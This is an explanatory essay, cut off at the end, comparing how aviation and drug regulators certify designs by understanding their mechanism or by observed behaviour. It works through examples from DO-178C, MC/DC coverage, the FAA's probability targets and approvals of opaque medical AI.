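# Certifying engineered designs by understanding how they work or by evidence of how they behave

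## What certification decides and the evidence it can use

Certification is the process by which a public authority, or a body acting for one, decides whether a design is safe enough to build, sell and use. Aircraft, medicines, the protection systems that shut down nuclear reactors and, in some countries, automated cars all go through it. The company that asks for the decision is the applicant, and the person or body that judges whether the evidence is good enough is the assessor. Engineers and regulators disagree about whether that evidence should be an account of how the design works, a record of how it behaves, or some mixture of the two. The disagreement has sharpened as designs have come to include software, and lately machine learning, that few people, if any, fully understand.

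### Who decides, and when

American aviation law divides certification between the applicant and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The statute, reprinted by OpenJurist, requires the head of the FAA to issue a "type certificate" on finding that an aircraft "is properly designed and manufactured, performs properly", and meets the regulations and minimum standards. Under the detailed rules in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, the applicant submits the design, test reports and computations, tells the FAA how it has shown compliance, and certifies that it has complied. The FAA examines the design and, after the tests and inspections, finds whether the aircraft meets the rules and whether any feature makes it unsafe. If a novel feature falls outside the existing standards, the FAA writes special conditions for it.

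A type certificate covers a design, not a single machine. Its holder can then obtain a production certificate, airworthiness certificates for individual aircraft and approval of replacement parts. The certificate includes operating limitations and normally has no expiry date. One decision can therefore allow hundreds of aircraft to fly, and any mistake in the design will be present in all of them.

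The FAA has to make that decision with very little experience of the aircraft in flight. The rules require flight tests before approval to establish "reasonable assurance" that the aircraft and its equipment are reliable. The minimum is 300 hours for an aircraft with turbine engines of a type new to certificated aircraft, and 150 hours for any other. Rushby (1993), in *Formal Methods and the Certification of Critical Systems*, describes a fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, which comes to about ten million hours. Three hundred hours is 0.003 per cent of that, and the rest accumulates only after the aircraft start carrying passengers.

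There are limited exceptions. An applicant seeking a type certificate for a surplus military aircraft may rely partly on the engines' service record with the armed forces to get them approved for use on that aircraft. For some aeroplanes approved to fly routes far from any diversion airport, the manufacturer must track and report engine shutdowns and other problems for at least the world fleet's first 250,000 engine-hours. Such reports can help correct a bad decision, but only after it has been made.

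### Three kinds of evidence

Suppose an assessor is asked to certify a footbridge 20 metres long and 2 metres wide. It rests on two steel girders and must hold a dense crowd weighing 5 kilonewtons (about half a tonne) per square metre.

*Mechanistic evidence* is evidence about how a design's parts and their interactions produce its behaviour. For the bridge, this is the load calculation. Leaving aside the bridge's own weight, each metre of length carries w = 10 kilonewtons. The bending moment, the turning effect the girders must resist, is wL²/8 = 10 × 20²/8 = 500 kilonewton-metres at mid-span. Each girder takes half of this. Dividing that half by the girder's section modulus, a measure of how well its cross-section resists bending, gives the stress in the steel. With a section modulus of 2,500 cubic centimetres, the stress is 100 megapascals, and a common structural steel yields at about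 275 megapascals. The engineer now knows how much strength is in reserve and where it comes from, so she can work out how a longer span or a thinner girder would change it.

*Behavioural evidence* comes from tests, trials, simulation or service, and concerns what a design does, whatever is inside it. For the bridge, it comes from the proof load test, in which a crew puts twenty tonnes of water tanks on the finished deck, measures the sag, removes the tanks and checks that the deck springs back. *Process evidence* concerns how people made and checked the thing. The bridge's weld records list who made each weld, their qualification, the procedure they used and the inspector who examined it.

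Each kind of evidence leaves a different gap. The calculation assumes that the bridge was built as drawn, and one bad weld makes that assumption false. The proof load will expose a weld weak enough to fail that day, but it reveals little about how the bridge will handle thirty years of corrosion or a crowd walking in step. The weld records can be perfect even if the girders are too shallow.

Aviation certification requires all three kinds of evidence. The computations and drawings are mechanistic evidence, and the ground and flight tests are behavioural evidence. The applicant must also inspect materials, parts and manufacturing processes to make sure they conform to the design, and these inspections provide process evidence. For complex systems, process evidence also includes development assurance, a planned set of requirements, reviews and checks meant to find and remove design errors.

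The value of process evidence for software is disputed. *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), by a committee of the US National Research Council, accepts that a better process can lead to better software, but finds the correlation too weak to count as evidence of dependability. A factory makes thousands of identical articles, so a sample is informative about the rest, but software teams rarely make the same article twice. Even an organisation with the best process can produce seriously flawed software. Jackson's *A direct path to dependable software* likewise calls for direct evidence that the software satisfies the claims made for it, in place of evidence that developers followed practices believed to work. Process evidence still has a necessary supporting role under both positions. As the committee points out, an applicant needs it to show that the software in the field is the same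 software that engineers analysed and tested.

### Random failures and design faults

An item fails when it can no longer perform a required function. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Failures and Failure Classification* gives the example of a shutdown valve that must close within 15 seconds. If the valve closes more slowly than that, it has failed. Whether something counts as a failure therefore depends on the specification, the written statement of what the design must and must not do.

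IEC 61508, the general international standard for electrical and electronic safety systems, distinguishes two kinds of failure by cause. A random hardware failure results from physical degradation, such as a seal perishing or a contact corroding, and occurs at an unpredictable time. A systematic failure has a definite cause that can be removed only by changing the design, the manufacturing process, the procedures or the documentation. This category includes failures caused by installation mistakes, such as a valve fitted the wrong way round. The systematic failures that most trouble a certifying authority come from *design faults*, which are errors present in every copy of a design from the start. A design fault can go unnoticed for years because it has no effect until a particular condition triggers it. It then causes the same failure each time that condition returns, until somebody corrects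 it.

A *failure rate* is the number of failures per unit of operating time. Under American rules, for example, once a twin-engine aeroplane is approved for routes up to 180 minutes from a diversion airport, its world fleet should have no more than 0.02 in-flight engine shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, or one in 50,000 engine-hours. Engineers can easily estimate failure rates for parts that wear out, because different copies fail at different times and they can count the failures and divide by the operating time. Failure rates from design faults are harder to estimate this way. A thousand identical computers given identical inputs will all give the same answer, right or wrong, so engineers learn no more about the program from running all of them than from running one.

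Rushby reports that official aviation guidance allowed a figure on the order of one in a billion per flight-hour to help judge whether a catastrophic failure of a *system* was improbable enough, but the industry's guidelines assigned no such number to the *software* inside it. His reasons for the omission are that software fails systematically and that nobody can measure rates so small. Lundteigen and Rausand mention a counterargument to the first reason, that a failure is random if the condition that triggers it occurs at random. But the probability of failure then depends on the surroundings as well as the design. The National Research Council gives the example of the Ariane 4 rocket's guidance software, which was dependable on that rocket but failed catastrophically on Ariane 5, where assumptions about its operating environment no longer held.

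An assessor who reads a failure rate in a supplier's data sheet should ask which failures it includes. According to Lundteigen and Rausand, manufacturers mainly count random hardware failures during a component's useful life, and can argue that their procedures have dealt with systematic failures. Users count everything that goes wrong, and their figures are often higher.

Design faults also undermine the standard defence against random failure, which is to fit duplicate parts. If each of two pumps fails once in a thousand demands, and the failures are independent, both fail together once in a million. But if the failures come from a fault in the pumps' design, and both pumps meet the condition that triggers it, both still fail together once in a thousand demands. This is a *common-cause failure*, in which several supposedly separate parts or versions fail on the same occasion for the same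 reason. Downer (2009) argues in *When Failure is an Option* that regulators' reliance on redundancy leads them to imperfect predictions for this whole class of technology.

### From tested cases to untested ones

Suppose the footbridge sags 30 millimetres under ten tonnes and 60 under twenty. Under fifteen it will sag close to 45, so nobody needs to test that load. The National Research Council explains this kind of inference by continuity: physical quantities mostly vary smoothly, so a few sample points support conclusions about a wide range. Physical objects do have thresholds, and a slender strut will take more and more load and then buckle without much warning. But engineers can use structural theory to estimate where the threshold is. The crew with the water tanks relies on that theory when it treats two measurements as enough, so even this simple behavioural test depends partly on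 mechanistic evidence.

In digital logic, a small change in input can cause a large change in output. Consider a processor that adds two whole numbers in 16-bit signed arithmetic, which can represent values from −32,768 to 32,767. Adding 0 to 32,767 gives 32,767. Changing one input bit, so that the 0 becomes a 1, makes the result wrap round to −32,768, which flips all sixteen bits of the output. This operation has about 4.3 billion possible pairs of inputs, and a few thousand tests on small numbers would all pass without revealing the wraparound. Rushby concludes that because computer systems in general lack continuity, there is little reason to expect untested sequences to behave like tested ones. He traces the problem to computers' ability to choose among many courses of action, which is also what makes them useful.

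Combinations of ordinary inputs can be as dangerous as extreme values. The National Research Council describes a fault in a car's electronics that set off the air bags if the driver pressed the brake while the radio was on and a rear window was moving. Testing each control by itself would not have revealed the fault. Engineers found it by using simulation tools to examine the electronic design, before any car needed a recall.

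Testing software is still useful. Programmers prefer behaviour that they can reason about, so most programs are well-behaved over most of their range, and a tester who knows that the processor uses 16-bit numbers will know to test 32,767. The committee requires the applicant to state how the tests performed relate to the property claimed, and to use analysis for whatever part of the claim the tests don't establish. The size of that part depends on how much somebody knows about the inside of the design.

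### Opaque for what reason, and to whom

A design is opaque when the people who must judge it cannot follow how it works. The applicant may not have disclosed how it works. The design may be too large. An assessor could read any page of a program with millions of lines, but could not read them all or keep every interaction in mind. Or the design may work in terms for which people have no concepts. A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from numerical weights tuned on data instead of from written rules. Even when a network is fully disclosed and fairly small, an expert may be unable to say what any of its weights is for.

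*How the machine thinks*, an article on algorithms that classify and rank people and messages, sorts opacity a little differently, into deliberate secrecy, technical illiteracy, and opacity that arises from the character of machine-learning algorithms and the scale at which they operate. An authority can address secrecy with a legal power to demand documents, and illiteracy by hiring people with the right expertise. For certification, it also helps to separate scale from character, because the remedies differ. More staff, better tools or a simpler architecture will reduce the problem of scale, but none of these measures will help if reviewers lack the concepts needed to understand how the algorithm works.

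The demand that somebody must understand a design is also incomplete until it specifies who. In practice, assessors understand much less than designers do. The third edition of the FAA's joint guide with industry describes the agency as involved "either directly or through their designees" (people authorised to act on its behalf) in nearly all individual compliance activities. The guide encourages a move towards less direct involvement, in which the FAA accepts a proven applicant's data without reviewing it. In *Watching the Watchmaker*, Downer (2009) argues that this kind of delegation is unavoidable because the manufacturer's engineers have tacit knowledge, which people gain by doing the work and cannot fully write down. Regulators lack that knowledge, so they hand over the technical questions and end up assessing whether the engineers deserve trust. The National Research Council's proposal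 would also leave reviewers knowing less than developers, though to a lesser degree, since its rule of thumb is that reviewing the case for a system should cost at most a tenth of what the case cost to construct.

The demand may fall on the designer instead, but a modern aircraft or a large program is designed by a team, each of whose members understands a part. This arrangement is weakest where the parts meet, since correct components can make up a faulty system, as the National Research Council observes. The slides *5 Criteria for Credibility* call it dangerous if no single person understands the whole argument that the system is dependable. A person could meet that standard without knowing every detail of the design, provided the argument is short enough.

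### Four positions

People who decide what counts as proof of safety have taken four positions. Some hold that an assessor should certify a design only when somebody can explain how it works well enough to show why it will not fail dangerously. Others accept a design whose mechanism nobody knows, provided that well-run trials or long service show that it does what it should. A third group asks for both kinds of evidence, arguing that each exposes mistakes the other misses. A fourth holds that nobody needs to understand the whole design if the assessor can check something much smaller. This can be a mathematical proof that the design meets its specification, or a runtime monitor, a simple separate device that watches the opaque component and overrides it when it is about to break a stated limit.

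## The case for requiring understanding, as aviation practises it

A test shows what a design did on one occasion. An engineer who understands how the design works can work out what it would do if a wire broke or a sensor stuck. This matters most for the failures that certification exists to prevent, which are too rare to appear in a test programme and could each kill everyone on board. The engineer can also tell which earlier results still hold after the design changes, and where to look when something goes wrong. These are the main reasons for requiring that a design be understandable before anyone approves it, and civil aviation has written them into its procedures.

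The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) is guidance on showing that aircraft systems are safe. Under it, the applicant must assume that any single component or connection will fail during any one flight, however improbable, and must show that the failure would not be catastrophic. A clean service record is not enough, because the applicant has to know what the component is connected to and what happens when it fails. One of the few exceptions, for failures so physically implausible that the FAA agrees they will never occur, also depends on a judgement about how the part works.

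Redundancy depends on the same kind of knowledge. The guidance treats multiple failures as one unless the applicant can show that they are independent. Two hydraulic pumps therefore count as redundant only if somebody has traced their power, fluid and wiring and found nothing shared that could stop both. Watching the pumps run for years would not establish this, because a shared weakness that appears once in ten million hours would probably not show up in that time.

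### From hazard to probability target

The process begins with a functional hazard assessment, in which engineers list each of the aircraft's functions, such as slowing it after touchdown, and ask what would happen if that function stopped, malfunctioned or operated at the wrong time. They grade each resulting "failure condition" by its effect on the aircraft and the people in it. The grade determines the condition's maximum allowed average probability per flight-hour and an assurance level, which sets how rigorously engineers must look for design errors.

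| Severity | Typical effect | Limit per flight-hour | Assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion (10⁻⁹) | A |
| Hazardous | A few serious or fatal injuries, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | 1 in 10 million (10⁻⁷) | B |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins or more work for the crew | 1 in 100,000 (10⁻⁵) | C |
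| Minor | Slightly smaller margins or more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 (10⁻³) | D |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | None | E |

The one-in-a-billion figure comes from Concorde. By the FAA's account, British regulators in the 1960s put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight-hours and roughly estimated that a tenth of them came from the design of aircraft systems. They reasoned that Concorde's systems should together cause less than one severe accident per ten million flight-hours. They found it impractical to add up every hazard to check that total, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, 10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight-hour.

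The FAA adopted the British approach in 1982. Its guidance that year offered structured methods of analysis, meant to supplement its staff's judgement, for cases in which "a design review cannot readily determine" the impact of failures. The 2024 guidance also treats analysis as a supplement to judgement. An applicant who calculates a probability below 10⁻⁹ has still not complied if experience indicates that the failure condition can occur.

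An engineer needs detailed knowledge of a design to calculate such a number. Suppose that losing both of two independent control channels would be catastrophic, and that each fails on average once in 100,000 hours. The crew notice at once if the main channel fails, but a failed backup stays hidden until a mechanic's next check, and the checks are 1,000 hours apart. At a random moment the last check was on average 500 hours ago, so the chance that the backup has already failed is about 500 × 10⁻⁵ = 0.005. The aircraft then loses both channels at a rate of 10⁻⁵ × 0.005 = 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, fifty times the limit. Checking the backup every ten hours reduces the rate to 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, which is within the limit. Passengers and crew would notice no difference between the two schedules for many years, but the engineer can see the danger because she knows that a failed backup stays hidden between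 checks.

This arithmetic works for parts that break. The FAA applies its figures only to hazards that are "statistically controllable", and considers it infeasible to assign probabilities to flight crew mistakes. Design errors need separate treatment.

### Simple items and complex ones

Engineers traditionally found design errors by testing a system exhaustively or inspecting it directly. The FAA still accepts these methods for simple systems. For highly integrated ones, exhaustive testing may be impossible because nobody can list all the system's possible states, or impractical because there are too many to test.

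DO-254, the aviation industry's standard for electronic hardware, classifies custom chips as simple or complex. According to the FAA's *Development Assurance for Airborne Electronic Hardware* (2022), a chip is simple only if tests and analyses can together ensure that it works correctly in all foreseeable operating conditions, with no anomalous behaviour. Any other chip is complex. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency has adopted the same classification in *AMC 20-152A Development Assurance for Airborne Electronic Hardware (AEH)*. A chip with three on-off inputs and four internal states has 32 combinations, which a technician can test in an afternoon. A chip with 64 bits of internal memory can have about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ states, and testing them all at a million a second would take more than 580,000 years.

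A device's complexity depends on how its parts interact as well as on its size. The FAA's *Best Practices for Airborne Electronic Hardware Design Assurance* (2022) describes a microcontroller whose several interfaces exchange data with its one processor core but not with each other, and classes it as simple. It classes another single-core device as complex because its interfaces do interact and its data paths can be rearranged while it runs. An item built entirely from simple items may also be complex because of how those items interact.

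Under the guidance, the FAA also classifies a chip with complex functions as complex even if an engineer has verified it exhaustively with formal analysis, a mathematical check of every case. Such a chip could theoretically count as simple under DO-254's wording, but the FAA bases the classification on what is in the design, regardless of how the applicant verifies it. The rule gives weight to how easily people can follow a design, even when a tool has checked every case.

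Development assurance exists for items too complex to meet DO-254's definition of simple. Because nobody can test every state of such an item, the applicant relies on development assurance to limit design errors.

### From requirement to code

Three industry standards describe this work. ARP4754B covers the aircraft and its systems, DO-178C the software, and DO-254 the electronic hardware. Applicants may propose other methods, but few software developers have done so. *Explicate ‘78* (Holloway, 2015) describes compliance with DO-178B, DO-178C's predecessor, as the primary route to approval for about two decades. DO-178C appeared in December 2011, and regulators recognised it in 2013. ARP4754B is newer, and its users are still working out how to apply it. SAE International's *ARP4754B Clarification Notice* (2026) explains some areas further, in recommendations that have no regulatory force.

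Ground spoilers are panels that rise from the wing after touchdown, destroying its lift so that the brakes can grip. If they rose just after take-off, the aircraft could crash. Suppose that the hazard assessment therefore grades this as catastrophic and the software controlling the spoilers is level A. Following ARP4754B, the systems engineers write a requirement that the spoilers shall deploy only if the crew has armed them and either the landing gear is carrying weight or the wheels are turning. They then have to *validate* the requirement by checking that it is the right one and that nothing is missing.

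Software engineers next apply DO-178C. They break the requirement into more detailed ones and write code to implement them. At each step they record links in both directions, a practice known as traceability. A reviewer can follow the links down to see whether every requirement has code to implement it and tests to check it, or up to ask why a piece of code is there. Engineers cannot trace requirements to a neural network's weights in this way, which is one reason regulators have started to develop a substitute called learning assurance.

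The assurance level determines how deep this checking goes and how much of it someone other than the author must do. For level A and B hardware, for example, the FAA expects people independent of the authors to validate the requirements, and a review to confirm that the detailed design covers them all. For level C, the applicant only has to show that the detailed design follows the company's design standards.

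### Coverage and what it can miss

*Verification* checks that the finished software meets its requirements and does nothing unintended. Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001) explain in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* that nobody has found an objective test measure of software quality. Aviation relies partly on *structural coverage* instead, a measure of how much of the program's structure the tests have exercised. At level C, the tests must execute every statement. Level B also requires them to produce both outcomes of every decision, and level A further requires modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC).

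Chilenski and Miller (1994), in *Applicability of modified condition/decision coverage to software testing*, define MC/DC as a requirement to show, by running the program, that each condition in a decision independently and correctly affects the outcome. The spoiler decision has three conditions:

deploy = armed AND (weight on gear OR wheels turning)

NASA's software engineering handbook recommends MC/DC where testing every combination of conditions is impractical. The three yes-or-no conditions here have eight combinations, but four tests are enough for MC/DC. Twenty conditions would have more than a million combinations, while MC/DC could need as few as 21 tests.

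| Test | Armed | Weight on gear | Wheels turning | Correct result | Result if the brackets are missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Deploy | Deploy |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | Stay down | Stay down |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | Stay down | Stay down |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Deploy | Deploy |
| Extra | No | No | Yes | Stay down | Deploy |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in whether the crew has armed the spoilers, and the result changes, so that condition affects the result independently. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for weight on the gear, and tests 3 and 4 show it for the turning wheels.

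Now suppose the programmer leaves out the brackets. The C programming language evaluates AND before OR, so the spoilers will deploy whenever the wheels are turning, armed or not, including during the take-off run. The faulty program passes all four tests, which achieve full MC/DC on it. The extra test in the last row would reveal the fault, and using it in place of test 2 would still give full coverage with four tests. But the coverage criterion doesn't determine which set the tester should choose. A reviewer can find the fault by following the trace link from the requirement to the line of code and reading that line.

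Coverage and traceability together are better at finding code that no requirement calls for. Suppose the programmer adapted the software from an older aircraft and left in a branch that raises the spoilers when a mechanic sets a maintenance switch. Engineers derive the tests from the requirements, and no requirement mentions the switch, so no test turns it on. The coverage report lists the branch as never executed, and the reviewer finds no requirement linked to it. The team must then delete the branch, write and validate a requirement for it, or show that it cannot run in flight. Even thorough testing of the spoilers' specified behaviour would not have revealed the branch.

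Hayhurst and Veerhusen's *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* reports an industry survey in which many developers called the MC/DC requirement difficult to meet and its cost exorbitant.

### What the process is meant to establish

DO-178C has 71 objectives by the count of the software company Lynx, and a reader can easily lose sight of what they are for. In December 2015 the FAA sponsored a workshop to find a shorter statement. The result was the Overarching Properties, which NASA published in 2019. As Holloway (2019), in *Understanding the Overarching Properties*, sets them out, a product deserves approval if it has three properties:

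- *Intent*: the written record of what the product should do is correct and complete, judged against what its stakeholders need, including safety assessors and regulators.
- *Correctness*: the product does what that record asks, under foreseeable operating conditions.
- *Innocuity*: any part of the product that the record does not require has no unacceptable effect on safety.

The missing brackets are a failure of correctness, and the forgotten maintenance branch threatens innocuity. The spoiler software could also fail on intent. On a flooded runway, the wings may still carry too much of the aircraft's weight for the sensor on its gear to trip, while the tyres skim over the water without turning. The software would then meet its requirement by keeping the spoilers down when the crew most needed them.

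Holloway imagines an infallible oracle that answers yes or no when asked whether a product has each of three properties. If every answer were yes, an official could approve the product without knowing how developers made it, or even what the properties mean. Since no such oracle exists, Holloway concludes that officials still need insight into how developers made the product. This argument supports aviation's present practice, but it justifies understanding only as a means of finding out whether a design is safe. Anyone with another equally trustworthy means could do without it.

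The method for establishing that a real product has these properties is less settled. Case studies in 2018 found deficiencies in the checklists the working group had drafted for this purpose, and the group turned to requiring an explicit argument for each product. Holloway also acknowledges that nobody has conclusively shown that the three properties are sufficient. In *From Skepticism to Understanding*, Daw and Holloway describe a trial on a neural network that monitors an aircraft battery's health. The investigators established innocuity but could not fully demonstrate intent or correctness, because they could not show that the data were representative enough.

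### The process-evidence objection

Most of what an applicant produces under these standards is process evidence: plans, review records, trace tables and coverage reports. These documents show that competent people looked for errors in an orderly way, but not how many errors remain. Graydon and Holloway point out in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment* that people often argue, usually implicitly, that software is fit for safety-critical use because it conforms to an appropriate standard. They write that little is known about whether the standards "work", or even what working would mean.

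Nobody has derived a failure rate from them, so the probability calculation is incomplete. The two control channels in the earlier example met the target with 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, but that figure covers only hardware failures. If both channels run the same program, a single design fault can disable both at once, and the engineer has no number to enter for it. Level A means that her colleagues searched for such faults as thoroughly as the standard requires, but it doesn't establish that one will appear less than once in a billion hours.

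The standards also leave much of their reasoning unstated. Holloway, in *Towards Understanding the DO-178C / ED-12C Assurance Case*, had to begin by working out what assumptions the guidance relies on. In his slides *Software Evidence in the Aviation Domain*, Holloway (2015) warns of "grave dangers" in emphasising evidence over argument. Rushby (2016) writes, "We don't really know why DO-178B worked". He concludes that without knowing which parts of the process make it effective, we cannot confidently predict how well it will perform on more autonomous systems or new methods of software development.

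Rushby also attributes several problems to faults in software requirements. The process is weakest here because traceability can show that code matches a requirement, but not that the requirement was right. Lynx, which has a commercial interest because it sells software to this market, likewise says that DO-178C gives little guidance on defining good requirements, and reports that detractors call it "safety by checklist".

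Critics also object that no single assessor understands the whole aircraft. The FAA delegates much of the detailed work, and for hardware it gives its staff worksheets for deciding how closely to be involved (FAA, 2017). In its 2024 guidance, the FAA calls a system complex when people need analytical tools to understand how it works, how it can fail or what a failure would do. Aviation therefore approves many designs that no individual can understand unaided, and critics can fairly ask in what sense it requires understanding.

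### The safety record and the division of labour

Defenders answer the first part of the objection with the safety record. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), which an international team wrote after two fatal crashes, still credited the FAA's certification process with a major role in an "exemplary" record. Over five years the world's airlines had averaged one fatal crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights, and American airlines had had one passenger death in more than ten years. The FAA itself says it keeps the Concorde figures because the safety achieved in service remains acceptable.

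The record is at least consistent with the original target. If an average flight lasts two hours, the worldwide figure is one fatal crash from any cause per 5 to 6 million flight-hours. If aircraft systems still cause a tenth of these crashes, as the British regulators estimated, the rate for systems is one per 50 to 60 million hours, well below the one per 10 million the regulators allowed.

But aviation's safety record also depends on pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers, and there is no comparable fleet of airliners whose makers ignored the standards. The record therefore cannot show how much traceability, MC/DC or the habit of building each new aircraft much like the last contributed to it. It is also evidence of behaviour, so even the people who most want designs that can be followed have to rely on years of observed results to show that their way of following them works.

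The division of labour is a better answer to the complaint about the lone assessor. A hydraulics engineer can understand the pumps, a programmer can understand the spoiler software, and each needs to know only how the other's system can affect theirs. The FAA's example is a system that predicts windshear, a sudden change in the wind. Its software may be very complex, but its possible failures are false alerts, misleading information and loss of the ability to predict. An assessor of the aircraft can reason about these failures without following the code, as long as specialists have checked it and recorded their findings.

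How well this arrangement works depends on the connections between systems. The FAA accepts separate safety assessments where interfaces are "relatively few and simple, and hence readily understandable", and warns that the task gets harder as interfaces multiply. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the rules for modifying an already certified aircraft did not require anyone to analyse all the interactions across the whole aircraft. It also concluded that, as systems grow more complex and interact in unforeseeable ways, complying with every applicable rule does not necessarily make an aircraft safe. Specialists who each understand their own part can still miss a hazard that arises between parts, unless someone is assigned to look for it.

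## The case for accepting behaviour without a known mechanism

Aviation's defenders ultimately cite its safety record, which shows how aircraft have behaved but not why. Medicine relies on that kind of evidence from the start. A company may sell a new drug in the United States without knowing how it works, as long as trials show that it works and that its benefits outweigh its risks. People who would accept machines whose workings are unknown often use drug approval as their model.

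### What the law asks of a medicine

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a drug only if there is "substantial evidence" that it is effective. The FDA's draft guide for applicants, *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), quotes the statute's definition of this as evidence from adequate and well-controlled investigations, from which qualified experts could fairly conclude that the drug will have the effect claimed on its label. The definition includes nothing about how the drug produces that effect.

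A controlled trial can show that a drug works even if nobody has a theory of the disease. Some patients recover on their own, and others feel better because they expect to. Suppose 300 of 500 patients recover on a drug and 200 of 500 on a dummy pill. If the researchers assigned patients at random, and neither patients nor doctors knew who was taking which, the drug is the only likely explanation for the extra hundred recoveries. Without a control, the researchers couldn't tell how many of the 300 would have recovered without the drug, so the FDA's regulations, which CustomsMobile reproduces, allow uncontrolled studies to support a claim of effectiveness but never to be the only evidence for it.

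The applicant must also show that the drug is safe. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), the FDA may refuse to approve a drug if the applicant has not tested its safety by all reasonably applicable methods. Since every drug has adverse effects, "safe" here means that the benefits outweigh the risks for the labelled use.

A known mechanism still helps an applicant. It may let a company shorten or skip the middle stage of trials, according to *Computational analyses of mechanism of action (MoA)*. The FDA has generally wanted two convincing trials, according to *A Guide to FDA's Evolving Interpretation* by the law firm Arnall Golden Gregory, but the 2026 draft describes how one rigorous trial with confirmatory evidence can be enough. The FDA attributes this change partly to a better understanding of biology.

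### Drugs that work for unknown reasons

Metformin, a treatment for type 2 diabetes, entered clinical trials in the 1980s, but *Computational analyses of mechanism of action* reports that how it works is still unclear. The philosopher Alex John London gives the example of lithium, which psychiatrists have used for half a century to stabilise mood without being sure why it works. Such cases often begin with phenotypic screening, in which pharmacologists look for a useful effect on cells or animals before they know which molecule in the body the drug acts on. According to *Non-clinical studies required for new drug development*, researchers may not have identified this molecule, called the drug's target, by the time the drug enters clinical trials, or even by the time it goes on sale.

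Fewer drugs lack a known target than people often suppose. *Identifying mechanism-of-action targets for drugs and probes* (Gregori-Puigjané, Setola and colleagues, 2012) cites published estimates that 7 per cent of approved drugs had no known target and up to 18 per cent lacked a well-defined mechanism. In a database of 1,382 approved drugs, the study found 127 with no primary target listed. It excluded 49 of these that did not suit its method, such as drugs applied to the skin and diagnostic agents. It compared the other 78 with chemicals whose targets were known and searched the literature. Only 13 drugs, about 1 per cent of the database, still had no plausible target.

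The share is higher among more recent approvals. Lau and Seifert (2025), in *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA*, classed the mechanism as unclear for 49 of the 583 new drugs that the FDA approved between 2013 and 2023, or 8 per cent. The figure for the European Medicines Agency was 12 of 424, or 3 per cent. They suggest that the FDA is more willing to accept treatments that nobody fully understands. But 32 of the 49 were drugs that only the FDA had approved, so the gap partly reflects which drugs each agency considered.

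Neither count shows how much anyone knew when a drug was approved, and a drug's target is only part of its mechanism. A chemist may know which protein a drug binds without knowing why that improves a patient's mood. The counts do show that regulators regularly approve drugs without a known mechanism, though these are a minority of approvals.

A stronger example from the 2012 study is the anti-nausea drug benzquinamide, which was generally thought to act on histamine and muscarinic receptors. Gregori-Puigjané and colleagues found no direct evidence for this in the literature, and in laboratory tests the drug had no substantial effect on those receptors. It did bind to several others, including dopamine receptors linked to vomiting. An assessor who insisted on a mechanism could have accepted the wrong one.

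### Accuracy before explanation

London applied this reasoning to medical AI in 2019. He argues that structural engineers can explain their decisions because they know almost all the causes at work in a bridge. Doctors usually lack such knowledge, and a careful trial is often more reliable than the theory that inspired it. About nine in ten drugs that enter development are never approved, and half of those that reach the final stage of trials fail there, although researchers had a reason to expect each one to work. Using an opaque program to read retinal scans is therefore similar to much of medical practice. If that program detects more disease than one whose reasoning doctors can follow, choosing the more understandable program leaves some patients undiagnosed.

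London wants regulators to approve each such program only for tasks on which researchers have measured its accuracy, using data from varied hospitals and trials that compare it with current care. He also wants audits after the program enters use.

London's argument needs three premises. Knowledge of causes in the field must be poor, which is more true of psychiatry than of hydraulics. The opaque program must be more accurate than any readable alternative, or patients gain nothing from the opacity. And the conditions of the trial must resemble those of use. A neural network for predicting deaths from pneumonia shows how the third premise can fail. It rated patients with asthma as less likely to die, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment saved many of them. London replies that the prediction was correct for patients receiving standard care, and that it would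 be a mistake to use it to decide who needs that care. This is a good answer once somebody has noticed the asthma pattern. Looking inside the model is one way to notice it, and an accuracy score on records from the same hospitals would not reveal it.

A later case supports London's distrust of theory. Biogen submitted two large trials of its Alzheimer's drug aducanumab, both stopped early because success looked unlikely. The FDA still approved the drug in 2021 because it reduced amyloid plaques, deposits in the brain that many researchers thought contributed to the disease. Lau and Seifert report that the EMA refused it, citing safety concerns and too little evidence that removing plaques helped patients. The FDA relied on a proposed mechanism more than the patients' results justified.

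Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, make a similar recommendation for a different reason. They argue that current methods of explaining a program's output are too unreliable to justify a decision about an individual patient. They call for rigorous validation, both internal (on patients from the source that supplied the training data) and external (on patients from elsewhere), and warn against making explainability a condition of clinical use. Better explanation methods would weaken their case but not London's. Their case also requires that external validation cover the kinds of patient the program will be used on. Ghassemi still sees a use for explanations in auditing systems for flaws and biases, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, a report of one of her talks.

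### Reliability as a reason to believe

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, offer a philosophical version of the argument, which they call computational reliabilism. On this view, a doctor is justified in believing a program's result if it came from a reliable process, meaning one that gives trustworthy results most of the time, even if she can't follow that process. For example, if there is good evidence that a program for recommending chemotherapy doses is reliable, she has reason to believits next recommendation.

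The program's credentials come from four indicators. Developers verify and validate the program by checking its answers against known solutions and experimental data. They use robustness analysis to test whether its results reflect real features of the problem or accidents of the model. Assessors consider its history of successful and failed uses, and experts judge the program and its output.

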